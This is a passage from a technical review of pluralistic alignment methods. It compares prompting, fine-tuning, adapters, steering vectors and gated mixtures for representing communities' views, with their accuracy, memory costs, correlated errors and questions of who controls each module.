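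Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, use a profile without asking the model to play anyone. Their few-shot regression method gives the model several candidate responses and asks it to score them on one attribute at a time, such as care or authority. Five similar examples with known scores act as a guide. Ordinary arithmetic then selects the response *j* with the smallest distance to the target profile *t*:

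√ Σₐ (*s*ⱼₐ − *t*ₐ)²

where *s*ⱼₐ is response *j*'s score on attribute *a*. Suppose response 1 scores 0.8 for care and 0.3 for authority, while response 2 scores 0.4 and 0.9. A target of (0.5, 0.8) selects response 2, and a target of (0.9, 0.2) selects response 1. The scores do not depend on the target, so a system can store them and serve any number of profiles without running the model again.

The regression method guards against a bias in ordinary prompting. Models told to favour responses low in every moral or quality attribute tended to drift back toward the high ones, while the regression method handled both extremes about equally well. Its overall advantage on moral questions was small. With Llama-3.3-70B, it chose the right response 58.9 percent of the time, compared with 54.8 percent for a prompt describing the target and 50 percent for random guessing. On a second dataset, about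 qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity, it was right 68.4 percent of the time, compared with 57.2 percent for the prompt.

The method chooses among candidate responses, so something else has to write the community's view first. Adams and colleagues also tested it on attribute profiles rather than groups of people. Like a value-based steering vector, a profile cannot distinguish communities that share values but take opposite positions.

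### Training one model for every perspective

In *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) tested whether a model answers better for a named perspective if it is trained to reason in writing first. They used the same steerable tasks as Feng and colleagues, with Value Kaleidoscope and OpinionQA.

They compared five methods on two small models. One only prompted the model to reason step by step. Another fine-tuned it on the correct answers without reasoning. Two more fine-tuned it on both answers and reasoning, with the reasoning written by people in one and by GPT-4.1 Mini in the other. The last used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several attempts at each question and gets a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of its reasoning.

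| Method (accuracy, %) | Value Kaleidoscope, Llama 3 8B | Value Kaleidoscope, Qwen2.5 7B | OpinionQA, Llama 3 8B | OpinionQA, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning prompt, no training | 62.4 | 65.5 | 53.5 | 55.7 |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 77.1 | 78.8 | 67.7 | 69.4 |
| Fine-tuning on human reasoning | 78.7 | 79.4 | not available | not available |
| Fine-tuning on machine reasoning | 76.9 | 76.1 | 65.8 | 66.1 |
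| Reinforcement learning | 81.1 | 81.3 | 72.3 | 70.2 |

Reinforcement learning gave the best results throughout. Both trained models also beat GPT-4.1, which scored 76.5 and 66.3 percent with a reasoning prompt alone. On Value Kaleidoscope, Modular Pluralism reached 63.3 percent with Llama 3 8B, less than a point above the same model with a reasoning prompt. But most of the improvement came from having labelled answers to train on. Plain fine-tuning raised Llama 3 8B by 14.7 points over the reasoning prompt, and reinforcement learning added another 4. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach would not beat Modular Pluralism without labelled data of the same kind as the test data, which many communities lack.

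The training target also discourages varied answers within a group, because these methods train the model to maximise OpinionQA's accuracy score, which favours stereotyping. A reward based on the group's full distribution of answers would avoid this, but Zhang and colleagues did not test one.

The researchers did check whether the written reasoning led to the answer. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet Llama's reasoning without the perspective and had it try to infer the answer. On OpinionQA, it succeeded for 70.3 percent of responses when Llama had been trained with reinforcement learning, compared with 94.6 percent when Llama had been fine-tuned on machine reasoning. The researchers read 20 of the mismatched cases from Value Kaleidoscope and found arguments for more than one side in all of them. They regard this as a sign of pluralism, but it is a drawback in a model meant to explain one community's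 position, because a reader could not reliably tell from the explanation what the community thinks.

### Prompts and community models on health questions

VITAL, Shetty and colleagues' health benchmark, compares prompting with Modular Pluralism on all three aims. Prompting was better at covering many values, and it also led on the steerable aim, where the two best methods for every main model were prompting and the unaided model. Modular Pluralism lagged further behind on situations that involve values than on survey questions.

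Modular Pluralism did better on the distributional aim, probably in part because averaging spread out its answers, as in the original tests. With aligned Qwen2.5-14B, entropy was 0.21 for the model alone, 0.31 with prompting and 1.04 with Modular Pluralism. Entropy was higher with Modular Pluralism than with prompting for seven of the eight aligned models. However, unaligned models used alone often matched the human distributions best.

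More elaborate prompts were not reliably better than simple ones. In *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare*, DeepSeek-R1 writes six personas for each situation, each with a core value, an ethical framework, a duty, an emotion and a stakeholder role. The paper compares these personas with Modular Pluralism, a router and the unassisted model, but not with a plain instruction to be diverse. Shetty and colleagues had tested that instruction on the same benchmark, and the two papers give identical figures for the unassisted models. Across the two papers, the plain instruction covered more values than the generated personas with four of the seven main models, including ChatGPT (32.2 against 21.1 percent).

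### Which arguments researchers have tested on recent models

Supporters of prompting argue that a strong model has already learned a lot about groups from its training text. The success of bare labels on Qwen3-32B and GLM-4-32B, both from 2025, supports this, as does GPT-4.1's lead of more than ten points over the untrained small models on OpinionQA. But Lutz and colleagues found that OLMo 2 with 7 billion weights simulated groups better than Llama 3.3 with 70 billion. The results may differ because Kim and Zhang's teams scored the most common answer, while Lutz and colleagues compared whole distributions and looked for stereotypes in free text. A larger model could be better at naming a group's majority view but worse at showing the range of views within the group.

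The argument that one model keeps views related to one another has much less support. It rests mainly on Williams and colleagues' test of Phi-3 Mini, a small model from 2024, in which persona prompts recovered only a little of the human pattern across ten groups. I know of no equivalent comparison of groups using a model from 2025 or 2026. Among individuals, Bang and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and GPT-6.1-Sol tied opinions too closely to party, so a single model can also overstate how connected views are.

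That result is also the most current evidence that persona prompts narrow the spread within a group. The evidence that labels misrepresent minorities comes from Llama 3.1 (2024) and the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, OLMo 3 and Ministral 3 families (2025). This evidence does not establish that the models give an outsider's picture of these groups, because neither Occhipinti and colleagues nor Lutz and colleagues compared the answers with both what outsiders say about a group and what its members say.

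Lutz and colleagues found good evidence that the results of persona prompting depend on phrasing in the 2024 and 2025 models they tested, from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. They combined three ways of assigning a role with three ways of conveying identity. Presenting the group's details as answers in an interview, or hinting at them with a name such as "Ms. Hernandez", reduced stereotyping and brought the models' survey answers closer to the group's. A developer can therefore improve a persona prompt just by rewording it, but a comparison with adapters or steering vectors that uses only one wording may understate how well prompting can work.

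Models also differ in how far they follow a prompt. Kim and colleagues asked ten models to express or reject certain values in short free-text answers. The answers from Grok-4, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemma-3-27B and GLM-4-32B shifted strongly in both directions, while those from Phi-4 and Claude-4-Sonnet changed little, especially when the prompt was to reject a value such as benevolence. Asked to play someone who rejects the well-being of those close to them, Claude declined and Phi-4 proposed a compromise. Few communities hold views that extreme, but a model that does not fully express unpopular positions when prompted may also soften a real community's views.

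These free-text results are more encouraging than those of Song and colleagues, who found that group labels shifted questionnaire answers but did not shift realistic responses in the direction seen in humans. A statement of values may carry over into ordinary writing better than a group's name does, although nobody has compared the two on the same questions.

The effect of a prompt can also fade during a conversation. Kim and colleagues told Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B to strongly value or strongly reject benevolence, giving the instruction only once at the start, then asked 100 questions. The answers drifted back toward neutral, slightly faster when the models had been told to reject benevolence. An adapter or steering vector stays active on every turn. A developer could repeat the prompt with each question, but Kim and colleagues did not test whether that would stop the drift.

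## What a shared base model saves and what it gives up

An adapter or steering vector needs more work than a prompt because someone has to make, store and run it, but it takes far less memory than a separate model for each community. The saving in computation is smaller, and the system still has to generate just as much text.

### Memory for six communities

The community models in *Modular Pluralism* start from Mistral-7B, which has 7.24 billion weights. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, one copy takes about 14.5 GB and six copies take 87 GB. A rank-16 adapter on all the linear layers has about 42 million weights and takes 84 MB, so one base model with six adapters fits in about 15 GB. A steering vector for one layer has 4,096 numbers and takes about 8 KB.

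These totals leave out the main model that writes the final answer. The table adds it in three ways.

| Community modules | Plain Mistral-7B as main model | 70B main model | 405B main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six full copies | 101 GB | 227 GB | 897 GB |
| Six adapters on one base | 15 GB | 155 GB | 825 GB |
| Six steering vectors on one base | 14.5 GB | 154.5 GB | 824.5 GB |

In the first column, sharing a base model cuts memory by 85 percent, partly because the base can also write the final answer with its adapters switched off, while six full copies need a seventh to do this. When a 405B main model writes the answer instead, sharing saves only 8 percent. The saving matters more as the number of communities grows. Separate models for 65 countries would take 941 GB, compared with 20 GB for one base and 65 adapters.

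Every design also needs working memory to store data for each token the model has processed, about 131 KB per token for Mistral-7B. Six comments of 512 tokens each therefore need 0.4 GB, nearly as much as the six adapters.

Training an adapter also takes less memory than full fine-tuning, although Feng and colleagues already had this saving because they trained their community models as adapters. A common training setup uses about 16 bytes for each weight it changes, so full fine-tuning of Mistral-7B would need about 116 GB. Training an adapter needs 14.5 GB for the frozen weights and less than 1 GB for the adapter. Both methods also need working memory. A steering vector made from persona prompts needs no training, only enough runs of the model to record its hidden states.

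### Six comments still take six comments' worth of text

With adapters or vectors in place of the full copies, the system still generates six comments, totaling up to 3,072 tokens, before it starts on an Overton answer. A single model prompted for diverse views generates only the answer.

However, a shared base model can generate the comments faster. For every token, the GPU has to read the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. If six requests use the same base model, the GPU can handle them as one batch and read the 14.5 GB of weights once per step. Six full copies would require reading 87 GB to generate the same six tokens.

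Steering vectors are easy to batch because the system only adds a different vector to each request. Adapters are harder because each request needs its own matrix multiplications. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) solved this by computing the base model's part for the whole batch at once, then each request's adapter part separately. For a rank-16 adapter on Mistral-7B, the adapter part adds about 0.6 percent to the arithmetic. Merging the adapters into the weights would avoid this addition but require a full copy of the model for each community. A server could instead add one adapter to the weights, subtract it and add the next, but it could then serve only one community at a time.

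S-LoRA keeps all the adapters in the server's ordinary memory and copies the ones it needs to the GPU. It uses the waiting requests to predict which adapters the next batch will need, and loads them in advance. If a rank-16 adapter takes about 85 MB, 256 GB of ordinary memory could hold about 3,000 of them. Sheng and colleagues report serving thousands of adapters on a single GPU, with up to four times the throughput of vLLM, a standard serving system that had only basic support for adapters at the time.

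They also say that grouping requests that use the same adapter can raise throughput, but warn that it can increase delays and treat adapters unfairly. If each adapter represents a community, users of the least requested one would probably wait longest.

Such systems can easily serve six communities. *LoRA Land* (2024) describes a web application that serves 25 fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B to thousands of users from one A100 GPU. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) lists later systems that compress the weights further or run adapters on small devices.

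A gated mixture saves less time. When Sun and colleagues ran CuMA on Qwen3-8B with one request at a time, it generated text about a fifth more slowly than a single adapter. At the published speeds, six comments of 512 tokens written one after another would take 89 seconds with CuMA and 70 with single adapters. Two rival mixtures that do not process a user profile took 105 and 112 milliseconds to produce a first token, nearly as long as CuMA, so most of the delay seems to come from running a mixture rather than from reading the profile.

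CuMA's peak memory was 16.2 GB, only 0.8 GB more than a single adapter's. That figure probably leaves out the embedding model that encodes the profile, because the model's 0.6 billion weights alone would take 1.2 GB at 16 bits.

### What modules on one base have in common

All modules built on one base model start with its gaps in knowledge and its caution, as do the six community models built on Mistral-7B. An adapter trained on the community's text can fill some of the gaps, but a steering vector can only use what the base model already contains. If every module also keeps the base model's refusals, the modules will sound alike on the questions where the communities differ most.

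An error in the shared base model can shift every group's estimate without narrowing the gaps between groups. Suppose 80 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B support a policy, and the base model's leaning lowers both modules' estimates by 10 points, to 70 and 10 percent. The gap is still 60 points, so the modules appear to separate the groups perfectly, even though both estimates are wrong. Averaging them gives 40 percent instead of 50, and adding more modules with the same leaning would not correct the error.

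A standard formula shows how much shared error limits the benefit of averaging. If *n* answers have equally large errors and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average is as accurate as the average of

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With ρ = 0, six answers count as six. With ρ = 1, they count as one.

Researchers have measured such correlations mostly on questions with a correct answer. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates, such as how many of something a city has. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tests 17 models that answer questions about images, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. The last column below applies the formula to six answers.

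| Errors compared | Correlation | Six answers count as |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates, same model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Estimates, different models | 0.59 | 1.5 |
| Images, same family of models | 0.67 | 1.4 |
| Images, different families | 0.53 | 1.6 |
| Forecasts, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.74 to 0.82 | 1.2 to 1.3 |

Answers from different models are more independent than repeated answers from one model, but six models still count as fewer than two independent sources. The figures depend on the test. In one of the four sets of results on estimates, the correlations were 0.73 within a model and 0.37 between models, so six different models would count as 2.1 independent sources. Some of the forecasting outcomes may also have appeared in the models' training data.

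Answers from six adapters on one base model probably vary more than repeated answers from one model but less than answers from different models, because training makes the adapters differ to some degree. None of these studies tested adapters trained on different communities' text.

### Whether building models separately makes them independent

Buying models from several developers may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent for random guessing among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another, it was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random guessing.

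Sharing a base architecture or a company increased agreement only modestly. After adjusting for accuracy and other features, the researchers found that agreement on the larger leaderboard was 7.6 points higher between models with the same base architecture and 6.6 points higher between models from the same company. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and architectures differed.

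The architecture figure probably understates how much modules on one base share, because two models can have the same design without starting from the same weights. A vision model that Meta built from one of its language models chose the same wrong answer as a closely related language model 97 percent of the time. But company names are a poor guide to independence, since a Google model and a Writer model with no publicly stated connection chose the same wrong answer 99.87 percent of the time.

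More recent evidence on model families is mixed. *Hidden Clones* found that models from the same family made significantly more similar errors, but the study of estimates did not. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that a Gemma model and a Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes, but it compared only a few models.

Local knowledge is closer to what a community module needs. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tests 15 models on Colombian legal questions. When models answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent, though some of these were probably lucky guesses. The vote did not correct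 misconceptions shared by models from many developers, and it discarded correct answers that only a minority gave.

Wrong answers to factual questions are different from opinions. For open-ended writing, the best-known evidence comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had more than 70 models answer 100 real user requests 50 times each, and they report 25 of the models in detail. They measured similarity by comparing the directions of the responses' embedding vectors, with 1 meaning identical. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, built by competing companies, used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining models may not produce real diversity if their training overlaps.

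These similarities are less striking against a better baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity between responses to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead uses responses to the same request that express different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and another that compares it to a thief. Such pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lower end of the range for responses from different models. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question in a similar style.

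Some convergence remains under the stricter test. Responses to the same request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs that expressed different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 80.5 percent of the responses used a river. This may reflect people's own habits, since the river is one of the oldest metaphors for time. Neither team had human responses for comparison.

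Schaeffer and colleagues also found that rewording the request increased the measured variety of the responses, more within each model than between models, but did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas. Most of these requests were for creative writing, so the results provide little evidence of how much models differ on politics or religion.

Together, the studies suggest that separately built models are somewhat more independent than copies of one model, but much less independent than one would expect from their separate weights. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* points to overlapping internet text and similar training on human ratings as possible causes of this similarity. Both factors apply to general-purpose assistants from any large developer. A model built mainly from a community's own language and writing might differ much more. However, these studies include no such model,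 and building one would require far more text than most communities have.

### Adding, correcting and withdrawing a community

Feng and colleagues tested whether adding one community model can fill a gap. They divided cultural descriptions by continent and trained a model on each part. They then added either the Asian or the African model to the original six. On GlobalOpinionQA, the Asian model reduced the distance from survey answers in Japan and India by 5.2 percent on average. The African model reduced it by 6.7 percent for Nigeria and Kenya. Other countries' results stayed about the same, so the improvement probably did not come merely from averaging in a seventh distribution.

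The gains are small partly because the system weights the models equally, so a seventh model contributes one seventh of the average, even on a question about its own region. The test ran 7B community models on survey questions, so it does not show whether the new models improved free-text answers.

Adding a module can change a system's answers even if the other modules' weights stay the same. Feng and colleagues combined their original political models with the cultural ones. With ChatGPT as the main model, coverage of values rose from 29.0 to 37.8 percent, but the error on OpinionQA's American survey questions also rose, from 0.346 to 0.470. Adding perspectives from around the world seems to have diluted the American ones. A developer who adds a community therefore has to retest the system on the existing ones.

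The designs differ in how much else a change affects.

| Design | Adding a community | Correcting it | Withdrawing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model or adapter | Train one module | Retrain that module | Delete that module |
| Gated mixture | Enter a new profile or retrain the pool | Retrain the pool | Retrain without the community's data |
| Steering vector | Make one vector | Replace that vector | Delete that vector |
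| Prompt | Write a description | Edit the description | Delete the description |

CuMA answers for a new profile using experts trained on other people's data. On new profiles from countries in its training data, its accuracy fell by 1.7 points for English-speaking countries and 2.4 for African-Islamic ones. Training the shared experts on a new community's data could change every other group's answers. Adding a ninth expert and freezing the first eight would leave those experts unchanged, but the gate would still need training and might then send existing groups to different experts.

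Steering vectors are stored as separate files but are not always independent in use. The spillover correction described earlier calculates each vector's strength from its overlap with all the others, so adding a vector to the calculation can change how the system steers toward every existing value.

Separate adapters make it easiest for a community to withdraw its writing, because the developer can delete that community's adapter and the others never learned from its data. In a gated mixture, the developer can reliably remove the community's influence only by retraining without its data. Deleting a persona-based vector or a prompt removes the instruction, but the base model keeps its representation of the group, which any user can evoke by naming the group. Under any of these designs, the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, and the base model may also have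 been trained on the community's public posts.

An adapter or steering vector works only with the base model it was made for, a dependence that separate models avoid. If the developer moves to a newer base, all the communities need new modules at once, each of which needs testing. In Modular Pluralism, the community models exchange ordinary text with the main model, so a developer can replace the main model without retraining them, or run one community's model on a different base from the rest.

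### Who controls a module

Because an adapter is a separate file, a community organisation could keep it, test each new version and decide who may use it. Reading the adapter's 42 million numbers would reveal almost nothing, so the organisation would have to judge it by the answers the model gives when using it. A prompt or written value profile is much easier to inspect because members can read it and object to a particular line. In a gated mixture, an organisation could see which experts the gate selects for its members, but it could not control those experts because other groups also depend on them.

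Whoever holds a community's adapter file may not speak for that community. The most active members of a forum could train an adapter that other members reject, and a rival organisation could publish a different one under the same name. Feng and colleagues also warn that hateful fringe groups could train community models on their own material. They ask developers to check that modules do not serve malicious purposes, which gives developers a veto over which communities the system represents.

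With an open model, anyone who can run the weights can attach an adapter or a steering vector. Customers of a closed commercial model normally can't do either themselves, because adapters require access to the weights and steering vectors require access to the hidden states. If the company sells fine-tuning as a service, customers can supply training data, but the company decides which models they may tune, what data it accepts and how long the tuned version remains available. Prompts need no special access, though the company's own instructions and filters may limit their effect.

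A community can also contribute to a closed model through text, by running its own module on an open base model and passing on the module's comments, as Feng and colleagues did with ChatGPT. The Overton and steerable modes need only ordinary access to the closed model, while the distributional mode also needs token probabilities, which a company may withhold. The community keeps its module, and building it as an adapter on a shared open base makes it affordable. But how much of each comment reaches the user still depends on the closed model, and its developer can change that model without asking the communities.
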